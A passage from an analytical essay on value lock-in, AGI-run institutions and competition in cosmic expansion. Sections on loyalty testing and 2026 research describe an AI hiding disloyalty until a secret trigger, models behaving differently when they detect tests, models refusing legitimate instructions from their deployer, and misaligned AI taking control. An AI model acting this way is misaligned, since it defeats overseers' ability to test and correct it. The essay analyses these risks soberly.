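Hanson and colleagues infer that these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. Slow ones would appear as huge altered regions in our sky, and astronomers see none, whereas fast ones are hard to observe because they arrive soon after their light does. The researchers estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

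If this is right, a first mover from Earth would get far less than the earlier figures for reachable galaxies suggest. Even 30 million galaxies would be only about 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion in Ord's estimate. Delay would also lose more territory. If two equally fast civilisations are due to meet in a billion years and one waits a million years to start, it loses about 0.15 per cent of its eventual volume, roughly seven times the loss from the expansion of space alone. That is still a small loss in return for a million years of preparation.

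The model doesn't predict what happens at the border, though Hanson and colleagues mention war, peaceful boundaries and even deliberate vacuum decay as possibilities. If Millidge is right about war between galaxies, the boundaries would probably stay roughly where the two sides met, and each side's share would depend on when it started and how fast it spread.

All these estimates assume that humanity's date of origin is typical of civilisations that could become grabby, and nobody can check that assumption with a sample of one. MacAskill gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out.

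The empty sky may also be weaker evidence that aliens are absent than the model assumes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without the huge energy use that astronomers look for, so the lack of visible signs doesn't rule out such expansion. Hanson and colleagues accept that alien regions might look only subtly different, in which case their estimate of expansion speed no longer holds. A probe from Earth could then reach a galaxy that had looked empty and find that someone else already held it.

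## How values could be kept fixed for very long times

North could hold its stars for a billion years and still abandon its founders' values if their heirs came to hold different ones. *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed argument that an institution run by AI could prevent this. The argument has four steps, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident of some than of others.

| Step | What the institution must do | Their confidence that it is feasible |
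|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keep a detailed record of its values without losing information | Solid |
| Alignment | Build AI systems that competently act on those values | Less certain, but likely with enough time and investment |
| Drift | Stop the systems' values from changing as they learn | Less certain, but more likely than not |
| Disruption | Survive disasters and prevent its own overthrow | Solid if it already dominates, except against aliens |

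They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology and stop changing. They think it is more likely than not that even a trillion years of stability is possible if no aliens interfere. More cautiously, they claim there is at least a 20 per cent chance that it is feasible. These estimates do not cover whether anyone would choose to build such an institution.

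### Storing values without errors

A written constitution leaves out most of its drafters' views, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as a computer emulation of a founder's brain or an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. The stored mind could hold instructions as different as "keep decisions democratic", "honour this religion" and "do whatever these people would have wanted".

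Computer memory sometimes fails by flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The remedy is to keep several copies of each bit, compare them regularly and reset them all to the majority value. If each copy fails independently with probability *p* between checks, three copies lose the bit only when at least two fail, which has probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

When *p* is 1 per cent, this comes to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three must fail to cause an error, and the probability falls to about 1 in 100,000. Each further pair of copies makes an error roughly 30 times less likely.

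Real memory is far more reliable than that. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden calculated how to preserve a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years, assuming that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day. With one copy, only 0.4 per cent of the bits would never flip. With three copies and a daily check, about two million errors would remain. With five copies, there is a 99.99 per cent chance of no errors. To guard against fires and earthquakes, Finnveden would keep all five copies at each of five sites, which takes 25 times the original storage.

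A commenter, Trammell, asked whether a civilisation that used 96 per cent of its storage for spare copies would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it would need this protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. A similar method protects calculations by having several machines perform each step and using the most common answer in the next one. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

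This works only if the machines fail independently. If they all have the same faulty chip, or install the same bad update, the majority will be wrong. The machines also need electricity and replacement parts for a billion years.

Even perfect storage does not settle what the stored values mean. Suppose the founders' rule is "one citizen, one vote", and a few centuries later citizens can copy themselves. Flawless copies of the rule would not settle whether a person with a million duplicates gets one vote or a million. A stored mind could decide, but it would first have to learn about the new world, and learning might change what it values. Error correction ensures that the computer runs the mind's reasoning accurately, so if that reasoning leads to new values, error correction will preserve those too.

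Human values consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which experience can alter, and the same may be true of AGI's values. If an AI system instead kept its values in a separate file that learning never changed, Finnveden thinks that protecting the file would be enough to keep them fixed.

### An institution run by AGI

MacAskill gives a concrete example in the Forethought essay on path-dependence. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. The power then gives the AGI control of the police and the army, or builds military robots that obey the constitution, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original AGI to check that their goals still match. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what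 they meant.

Values could be kept fixed without a single power ruling the world. One country could do it within its own borders, or two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that their AI systems enforce. Each would then have to verify that the other's military systems were really loyal to the treaty, which would take much better tools for reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

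The institution's AI systems must be aligned with it, meaning that they pursue its goals competently and that their mistakes are accidents, not attempts to defeat it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. They argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the problem:

- Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence.
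- A dominant institution could ban competing AI, which would leave it free to use slow and expensive methods.
- The systems' values would only have to be close to the founders'. A founder might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to an AI system over a hundred imperfect handovers between human generations.

The second point applies only to an institution that already dominates. While North is still racing South, it can't ban South's systems or spend decades studying its own. If it uses poorly understood AI to win the race, it may have no chance to align its systems carefully afterwards.

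Emulated humans would inherit the goals of the people they were copied from, but those goals are partly selfish. A thousand copies of one founder might each put its own happiness first and end up fighting the others.

### Checks on drift, and what they cost

An institution might keep its values fixed even if its individual AI systems sometimes drifted. For an important or unfamiliar decision, it could start up a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to drift. But the copy would know nothing about the past ten thousand years, so a clever or careless briefing might lead it to almost any verdict. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests starting up many copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and letting them discuss what further copies should hear. If the verdict depends on the order, something is wrong with the process. Consulting copies this way would be too slow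 for everyday decisions, so ordinary systems would try to predict what the fresh copies would say.

The institution could reset most of its AI systems to a tested state after every task, but they would lose what they had learned. A system working on a twenty-year research project would need to remember its earlier work, so the institution would have to let some systems keep their memories. Copies that had spent less time on the work would supervise these systems and approve each new design, though they might not fully understand what they were approving.

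A majority vote among copies with slightly different histories removes random drift for the same reason that it removes random bit flips, though it takes several times as much computing. It doesn't correct mistakes that every copy makes. If five copies each err independently 1 per cent of the time, their majority errs about once in 100,000 decisions. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that an argument exploits a flaw they all share, the majority errs about a hundred times as often, and adding more copies won't fix the shared flaw.

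In the forum discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, gave an example of such a flaw. A civilisation has committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument for a design that produces twice as much from the same resources. The argument exploits a widespread flaw in the civilisation's reasoning, and the new design actually produces something else, so everyone works against the original goal while remaining loyal to it.

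A very cautious institution could avoid dangerous arguments by forbidding inquiry. It could train simple AI systems to recognise and block troublesome ideas, stop all work in philosophy, or stop technological progress as well. But it might then never discover that its values are based on a mistake, and if it froze technology too early, it could not leave the Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable in one to two billion years.

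Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that caught every bad argument, and noted that new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. Dai also thought feasibility was the wrong question, because if the only workable method of lock-in destroys 99 per cent of the future's potential value, that loss matters more than whether the method works. Finnveden broadly agreed about the danger of faulty reasoning, and called a ban on philosophy a bad idea. But the loss of philosophy might not deter a fanatical ruler who placed no value on it.

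All these checks rely on tests of loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, so that they can spot anything that would reveal the test. Even then, they could not stage some situations. A disloyal system could plan to behave well until it saw the prime factors of a certain huge number. It could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester could find them. The institution would need to detect such a plan in the system's internal computations, or supervise the system closely whenever something unprecedented happened.

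If the AI systems can suffer, an institution that constantly resets them, deceives them and puts them through simulated crises might also do them terrible harm.

### Disasters, rebels and rivals

Finally, the institution would have to survive threats from outside its own systems. Ord estimates a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will cause extinction or permanent collapse this century. The worst asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their damage by blocking sunlight with dust, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power could keep running until the dust settled.

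People inside the institution's territory could not bring it down by going on strike, because loyal AI systems would do all the essential work. To stop active rebellion, it could in principle assign an AI system to each person to watch them. *AGI and Lock-in* calls this affordable, and estimates that enough computing to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, seven times world output. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so ten years later the bill might be from $2.3 trillion to $117 trillion. The claim that this is affordable therefore depends on further cuts in price or on the great wealth that AGI might bring.

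Much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to prevent others from building very destructive weapons, raising a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity, because a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a divided one would survive.

All this assumes that one institution already dominates. When a reader of *AGI and Lock-in* suggested that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in, Finnveden agreed. But the rivals might instead set up a joint institution to enforce a compromise, or each might stabilise itself behind strong defences.

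### Colonies that cannot ask the centre

An institution with complicated values would probably want one central authority to interpret them. Other systems would only need to understand what that authority wanted and ask when they were unsure, and its rulings would keep regions from drifting into different interpretations. Because the central authority could itself go wrong, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

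Most colonies in a galaxy would be too far from a central institution to consult it. A colony 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer. An institution that only wanted to outlive the Earth could stay within a few neighbouring star systems, where an answer takes years. One that wanted to spread across the whole galaxy would have to give each expedition its own copy of the original minds and all the machinery for checking drift. The colonies might still develop different customs for carrying out the same goals. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that they carry identical rules for settling such differences whenever they meet.

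If each of 100 billion star systems had a one in a million chance of its values drifting permanently, about 100,000 would drift. If defence were much easier than attack, this would hardly matter, because the drifters would hold a millionth of the territory and could not take more from others. But while much of space was still empty, a colony that had come to value only expansion could claim far more than its share.

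### Long lives, designed heirs and edited minds

MacAskill describes three other ways for values to persist, which don't require a stored constitution. One is that powerful people might stop dying. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also stop biological rulers from ageing, although Sandberg has estimated that this would have extended the average dictator's rule by only four years.

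The economist Robin Hanson, who co-wrote the paper on grabby aliens, replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality is not enough to keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values change greatly. People change their minds as they get older. Software never dies, but programmers keep changing what it does, and it tends to decay. Hanson also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate, protected module. His reply is strong against arguments that rely on immortality alone, but weaker against *AGI and Lock-in*, which is mostly about how to detect and reverse such changes.

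A society could also design its successors to share its values. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then need no secret police, because the whole population would sincerely support the regime. Values could also become fixed in a free society if each generation made sure that the next shared its moral convictions. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances mainly because older scientists die and newcomers replace them. If moral progress also depends on new generations bringing new views, it could end once people design their successors to agree with them.

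Third, people might edit their own beliefs and desires. A zealot might choose to be permanently certain of a religion, or a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some changes would be self-preserving, such as adding a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire.

Critics object that these tools could just as easily speed up change. People who can edit their desires may adopt new ones like fashions, and groups that stay flexible may outcompete those that don't. AI systems could also create a feedback loop by giving people whatever they want while helping to shape what they want next. People might approve of each change, but after many changes their values might bear no resemblance to the original ones.

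People can reverse a fashion, but not a self-modification that prevents further changes to their values. If 1 per cent of the minds that are still flexible freeze their values each century, 63 per cent will have done so after 10,000 years. But their values may have changed a lot by then, and different minds will have frozen theirs at different points. Self-modification could therefore make values very stable without preserving the first mover's. Competition might still eliminate groups with frozen values, unless territory were easier to defend than to conquer.

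### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could begin to entrench itself before it had all this technology. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of keeping power for 10 years, and who use that time to find ways to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible to reach, since AGI could arrive within a few years or decades. His post *Bootstrapping to viatopia* adds that entrenchment can deepen as well as last longer. A group might at first secure only its own position, and later fix particular laws or values.

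Whether such a regime lasts depends on how quickly its risk of failure falls. If *p*₁ is the chance that it falls in its first term, *p*₂ the chance that it falls in its second if it survives the first, and so on, then the chance that it never falls is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) …

If every *p* is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. The table compares three regimes that all start with a 5 per cent risk.

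| Risk of failure | Survives 20 terms | Survives 1,000 terms | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every term | 36% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 … | 83% | 69% | 0 |
| 5%, then half as much each term | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the bottom row the risks add up to only 10 per cent, so a regime that gets through its first few terms is almost safe. In the middle row the risk keeps falling, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit. The regime eventually fails, though it has about an even chance of lasting a million terms.

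Longer terms also help a regime last. If each term is twice as long as the one before, as in MacAskill's example, 20 terms last more than 10 million years. Even a regime with a constant 5 per cent risk of ending in each term then has a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long.

To survive for ever, a regime would have to reduce every risk in this way, including those it does not control. If it eliminated all danger of revolt and drift but an outside threat still had a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of ending it each century, it would last about a million years on average. The halving is also an assumption, since a government that gains better surveillance each decade may at the same time face new weapons, new rivals and AI systems it understands less well.

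### How stable AI values are in 2026

The argument assumes that people will be able to give AI systems the values they choose and check that those values last. Researchers have recently tested both assumptions on language models. Their experiments last only as long as a conversation, a simulated job or a training run, rather than centuries, and most of the models are weaker than the best current ones.

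Models have become better at keeping to an assigned goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), every agent tended to drift further from its goal in long tasks and under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues gave newer models the same simulated job of managing a fund for maximum profit, while messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. All but one, the older GPT-4o-mini, kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

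The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift once they were given its record. Some other models seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the experiments. This matters for the plan to consult restored originals, because a fresh copy may be loyal when it starts up and still pick up its predecessor's drift from the files it needs to read.

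Further training can also weaken a model's values, even when the subject is unrelated to them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports training several models on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry. Afterwards, the success rate of one set of attacks on their safeguards rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the training kept the rate at about 2 per cent. A small amount of regular maintenance therefore prevented the erosion, much as Finnveden and colleagues would hope.

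Other methods may need less maintenance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shaped models' values during their initial training and found no general loss of alignment after further training on more than 700 million tokens of harmless material. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that a model given extra training in beneficial traits was harder to steer towards bad behaviour with harmful prompts.

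The values that resist change in an AI model are sometimes ones its developer does not want to keep. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes alignment as "selectively sticky". Later training can break a model's safety habits, yet on particular decisions the same kind of model may refuse a legitimate instruction from the company using it. Additional training sometimes made this resistance worse. An institution might therefore entrench its founders' mistakes more firmly than their principles.

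It is also unclear how far today's models have coherent values to preserve. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values of newer and larger Qwen models cluster more tightly than those of earlier ones. But Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found significant incoherence even in the most capable models they tested. They found no sign that greater capability removes it, though time to reason helped. The two findings are compatible, since a model's answers can fall within a narrow range and still contradict one another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adds that a model's measured preferences depend on the setting in which people use it, so a test in one setting may be a poor guide to its preferences in another.

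An AI system may distort its founders' values before any drift begins, then preserve the distorted version. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), researchers gave simulated people the values of different survey respondents and let them talk. By a strict measure, values drifted during the conversations in only 1.9 per cent of characters with the most stable model and 6.4 per cent with the least stable. But the models were bad at portraying moderates, many of whom shifted towards more traditional views.

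Testing may be the weakest part of the plan at present. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this can bias the results either way. A model may behave well because it knows someone is watching, or badly because it knows nothing in a simulation is real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it behave more as it would in normal use. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a very similar method, but one early result is far from a dependable test.

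Copies might also find it harder to check one another as they learn. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, a standard way to improve models' reasoning. When models from the same starting point learned a new kind of task in separate training runs, each developed its own odd use of language, and they became less able to follow one another's reasoning. A restored original might also struggle to follow the reasoning of a much-changed successor, and two colonies that had trained their systems separately for a million years might have the same problem.

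None of this refutes the claim that a rich institution with plenty of time could keep values stable, and the success with replayed safety examples gives that claim some support. The evidence is more worrying for a first mover in a hurry, which would have to rely on methods much like those of 2026.

### If alignment fails

In the forum discussion, Michael Plant noticed a tension between the fear of lock-in, which assumes that people can control AI, and the more common fear that they can't. Finnveden replied that alignment may be solvable in principle even if no one solves it in time. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future.

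Finnveden and colleagues think that if people deploy AGI widely before they can align it, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling than humans are to stay in charge with the future still open. The first mover into space might then be an AI system with goals that nobody chose. MacAskill expects such a system to go on building a growing civilisation, whether or not it had killed anyone.

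An AI that had taken control could use many of the same methods. It could copy itself exactly, correct errors in its memory and consult earlier versions of itself. If its values were as incoherent as those that Ajayi and colleagues measured, it might have no settled goal to preserve, and its civilisation could drift. It would also face an alignment problem whenever it wanted to build a more capable successor. But even if it failed to preserve its own goals, the human founders' values would not return as long as it kept control.

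MacAskill points out that people who regard an AI takeover as a disaster for the long-term future are already comparing possible first movers. They must think a civilisation run by the AI system would be worse than one run by people, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

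## Which values would expand first, and how much that matters

Two of the five pictures of the future in *AGI and Lock-in* would make a first mover's values unimportant. In one, competition replaces them with whichever values spread fastest. In the other, reflection leads every civilisation to the same values, whatever values it started with.

### Life at the edge of the wave

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models how competition would shape settlers who spread from star to star. In his model, each colony grows until it can launch "seeds", probes that start new colonies. Nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so each star goes to whoever lands there first. Colonies have different preferences, which they pass on to the colonies they start, and each decides how much of its resources to put into seeds.

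Colonies that put more into fast, tough seed probes reach the next stars first, and the rest find those stars occupied. After enough generations, everyone at the front descends from settlers who put staying there above almost everything else. This can happen without anyone being conquered or changing their mind.

At the front, only one seed from each colony survives to found another, on average. If more survived, some colonists could pull ahead by accepting heavier losses in return for speed. Tough seeds are therefore extremely valuable. Suppose the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, and one plain seed in a trillion arrives. A seed twice as tough, meaning it can travel twice as far at the same risk, will arrive one time in a million. Doubling its toughness again raises that to one in a thousand. A thousand of these toughest seeds would then produce as many arrivals, on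 average, as a trillion plain ones.

Hanson compares competitive space settlement to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers who fall behind rush to catch up instead of building anything lasting, and they ignore resources that can't support rapid growth.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes such a frontier a million years from now. Its settlers allow themselves few luxuries but may still find their lives worthwhile. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that the paper's assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He does not recommend this future or treat it as a firm forecast.

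Whether competition gets this far depends on the period that begins when rival groups can first settle other stars. While the home system is still growing or inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces to overrun any early breakaway. This becomes harder once its growth slows. After enough varied settlers are far enough away, nobody at home can influence what happens at the frontier. A government that wanted to choose the settlers' values would have to act before then.

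Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a bleaker possibility, in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. In one scenario, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient software modules until nobody conscious is left. In another, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because play and conversation no longer help them compete. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. If so, the central control that people fear would cause lock-in may be the only reliable way to stop competition from determining which values survive.

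### Neighbours and distant rivals

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* generalises Hanson's argument. Some values lead to more expansion than others, so whoever ends up with the most territory will tend to hold values that favour expansion. Agents who want to spread for its own sake will probably settle more territory than agents who regard settlement as a kind of pollution. This selection could happen between groups within one civilisation, or between civilisations that started on different planets. An early value lock-in would prevent selection within a civilisation but not between civilisations.

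A simple model shows how different the two are. Suppose two groups start at the same time, a distance *d* apart, and one is slower by a small fraction *s*. Ignoring the expansion of space, the slower group arrives first only inside a sphere with a radius of about

*d*/(2*s*).

If the groups start 10 light years apart and one is 1 per cent slower, the slower group is confined to a sphere with a radius of 500 light years. The faster group surrounds it and takes everything beyond. If they start a billion light years apart, the sphere's radius is 50 billion light years, which is further than anyone can travel, so the faster group never surrounds the slower one. A civilisation with neighbours on every side, all 1 per cent faster, would lose only about 1.5 per cent of its territory.

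One commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* called selection between civilisations extremely weak. The commenter thought selection within a civilisation would be fairly weak too, because it needs many diverse agents who compete for a long time. The thesis gives two reasons to expect stronger selection. Advanced AI could make the competition faster and fiercer, and settlers in a hard race might lack the unusual freedom people have today to value almost anything.

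Moral scruples could also be a handicap, depending on how many ways there are to reach the best technology. Another commenter imagines that a civilisation can reach technological maturity only by running software that suffers. Anyone who refused to run it would lose to rivals who were willing. If there were many other ways to reach maturity, refusing might put them at almost no disadvantage.

### Expanding first and enjoying it later

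The main reply to Hanson comes from Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. In 2012 he imagined two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts if they wait to build good societies until they have claimed everything within reach. If they stopped to build one at each star, the Locusts would win.

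This only requires their probes to carry instructions to change course later, or to obey orders sent after them. A probe already has to carry an AI system, star maps and a vast technical library, so Shulman guesses that the instructions would add about a billionth to its data and slow it by perhaps a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

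The formula for two neighbours shows how much depends on that guess. The table gives results for neighbours that start 10 light years apart and can each travel 13 billion light years.

| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | Radius within which they arrive first | Their share of everything in reach |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years | 50% |
| One part in 10 billion | 50 billion light years | 45% |
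| One part in a billion | 5 billion light years | 6% |
| One part in 100 million | 500 million light years | 0.006% |

If a billionth more data slowed the probes by a billionth, the Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything. But the table doesn't account for chance. A probe that is slower by one part in 100 million falls 100 years behind over 10 billion light years. If dust and failed landings changed arrival times by thousands of years, that lag would hardly affect who arrived first. Shulman's argument therefore works if the speed penalty is tiny, or if chance affects arrival times more than the penalty does.

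The expansion of the universe also helps the Eudaimonians, because it limits how far anyone can go and so brings the race to an end. Without that limit, any handicap would eventually make them lose. But as the last free galaxies fill up, using more resources to go slightly faster stops being worthwhile, and the Eudaimonians can keep what remains for happy lives.

### When light sets the pace

Spending on things other than growth puts a bloc at a much greater competitive disadvantage while resources limit growth. Suppose one bloc spends a tenth of its output on its citizens' enjoyment and therefore grows at nine-tenths of its rival's rate. By the time the rival has doubled 55 times, which is about the number of doublings needed to build a full Dyson swarm, the bloc has doubled 49.5 times and is 45 times smaller.

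Near the speed of light, the same generosity costs much less speed. Sandberg considers a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they travel at

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

With *f* at one-tenth, the speed is 0.995*c*. If the civilisation sets aside a tenth of its matter for other purposes and launches the same probes with the rest, they travel only about 0.12 per cent slower. But if two neighbours start 10 light years apart, that difference is enough for the slower one to be shut in after about 4,200 light years. Moderate spending during the race is therefore risky, even at speeds close to that of light, and postponing the spending is much safer.

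The length of each trip matters too. Sandberg points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so evolution acts over many generations. At 10 light years a hop, crossing the Milky Way takes 10,000 generations. A strain of settlers that founded 1 per cent more colonies each generation would outgrow the others by a factor of about 10⁴³ if there were room. If probes instead fly straight from the Sun to each galaxy, there is only one generation and the advantage is 1 per cent. Hanson assumes that seeds cannot travel a million light years reliably and rapidly, so he and Sandberg disagree largely about engineering.

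Even in Hanson's model, competition shapes values at the front much more strongly than values in the regions behind it. Hanson notes that a few settlers could stay behind with very little disadvantage to their relatives at the front. They could then fill the surrounding empty stars and, if defence is as easy as Hanson assumes, hold them. Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the front, so its character would depend on what those few settlers happened to want. Hanson calls their choices "somewhat arbitrary" because competition barely affects them, so a first mover's values could survive in these regions.

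### What competition still rewards

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general form of Shulman's argument in 2013. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Christiano suggests that we don't see this in nature because animals don't plan for distant outcomes and parents can't pass on their values accurately. Human organisations have a similar problem because they must all hire from the same pool of people. If AI removed these obstacles, natural selection might stop favouring one ultimate goal over another.

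Patience would still be an advantage. Suppose two investors both earn 5 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of the return. After a thousand years, the first is about 118 times as rich. Christiano therefore expects people who care about the distant future to end up with most of the influence. This made him fairly optimistic, because people's wishes for the distant future tend to be more generous than their wishes for next week.

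In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that patient investors growing rich would guarantee a good future. A patient person might be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology. Building wealth this way is also slow. If people make the most important decisions about space within a few decades of AGI, patient investors won't have had time to get rich.

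Some groups can't win by waiting. A group that cares only about people alive today has no use for a galaxy it will reach in a million years. A group that thinks other stars should remain untouched couldn't claim them without violating its principles, although it might send probes only to keep others out. Competition may therefore eliminate many views that people hold now, even if it gives neither Eudaimonians nor Locusts an advantage.

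### The kind of people who seize power

A struggle for power on Earth could decide who sends probes to other stars. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill worries that the people most likely to become global dictators are also unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They might, for instance, torture their enemies for entertainment, which an average person with the same power would be less likely to do.

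A trait that is rare in the population can be much more common among people who gain absolute power. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of people are sadistic, and that sadists are 20 times as likely as others to seek absolute power and get it. About 17 per cent of dictators would then be sadists. MacAskill supports the general claim with two articles on the psychology of dictators, but these don't establish how large the effect would be in a future takeover. The effect might be much smaller if the first mover were an elected government or an alliance.

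A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* thought the people now competing to control AGI are more grasping than average, but not drastically so, and that nationalising their projects might reverse the trend. The reply was that selection for grasping people has hardly started. In a real race for space, cautious people who joined a project to make it safer would slow it down. The project could then push them out, or lose to a project that had never let such people in.

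### Would reflection bring everyone to the same place?

A dictator's control would matter less if the dictator eventually became wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a dictator, with good advice and enough time, would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it. They ask whether most people with power would agree about what is good, be right about it, and want to act on it. (For the first mover's identity not to matter, it would be enough that everyone agreed and acted accordingly, even if they were all wrong.)

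Things such as health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different beliefs already want them. This is one argument for expecting agreement, but the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of these things. Suppose one group thinks a good life is full of pleasure, and another thinks it is one in which people get what they want. Both would cure diseases. But with almost unlimited technological power, the first group might turn people into beings who feel constant, featureless bliss and want hardly anything, which the second group would regard as a disaster.

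People today also conform for practical reasons. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Such pressure might disappear among civilisations light years apart. Nobody has reflected for very long yet either, and values that are similar now may diverge with more reflection, just as two people who set out from the same spot will be close together after walking 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

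Past moral progress is another reason for hope, since slavery is now illegal and most dictatorships at least pretend to be democracies. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that we judge progress by the values we ended up with, so history was bound to look like progress to us. The trend might be an accident of who industrialised first and who won the big wars, or it might depend on the economy's need for educated workers, which AGI could end. Even if the progress is real, much of it happened because mistreated people organised and protested. The chickens that humans kill, some 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither could digital servants designed never to complain.

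Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic, which would end some moral disagreements. But people choose their advisers, and politicians usually hire those who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether the goals are wrong. Even if an adviser told you that after a million years of thought you would no longer see any reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably keep favouring your partner.

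Great wealth might make people more generous, because one person can enjoy only so many houses, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as wanting a thousand more years of bliss, more galaxies for a collection, or a larger monument than a rival's.

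MacAskill and Moorhouse rest their main argument on the nature of morality. If there are objective moral facts, they might be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't care, or people might avoid learning them, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If there are no such facts, and what is good for you depends on what you would want after ideal reflection, then nothing would lead different people to the same answer. Even two people who wanted as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a huge range that no human has ever had, and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

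The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. If there are no moral facts, it would be a strange coincidence if everyone reached exactly the same conclusions after reflection. If there are, whether people would act on them depends on their psychology, and a civilisation that could redesign its own motives might act differently from us. The argument also requires very exact agreement, because MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible. Someone who would be content with any free, peaceful and happy civilisation needs much less agreement, and could reasonably worry less about which free country expands into space first.

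### Trading galaxies

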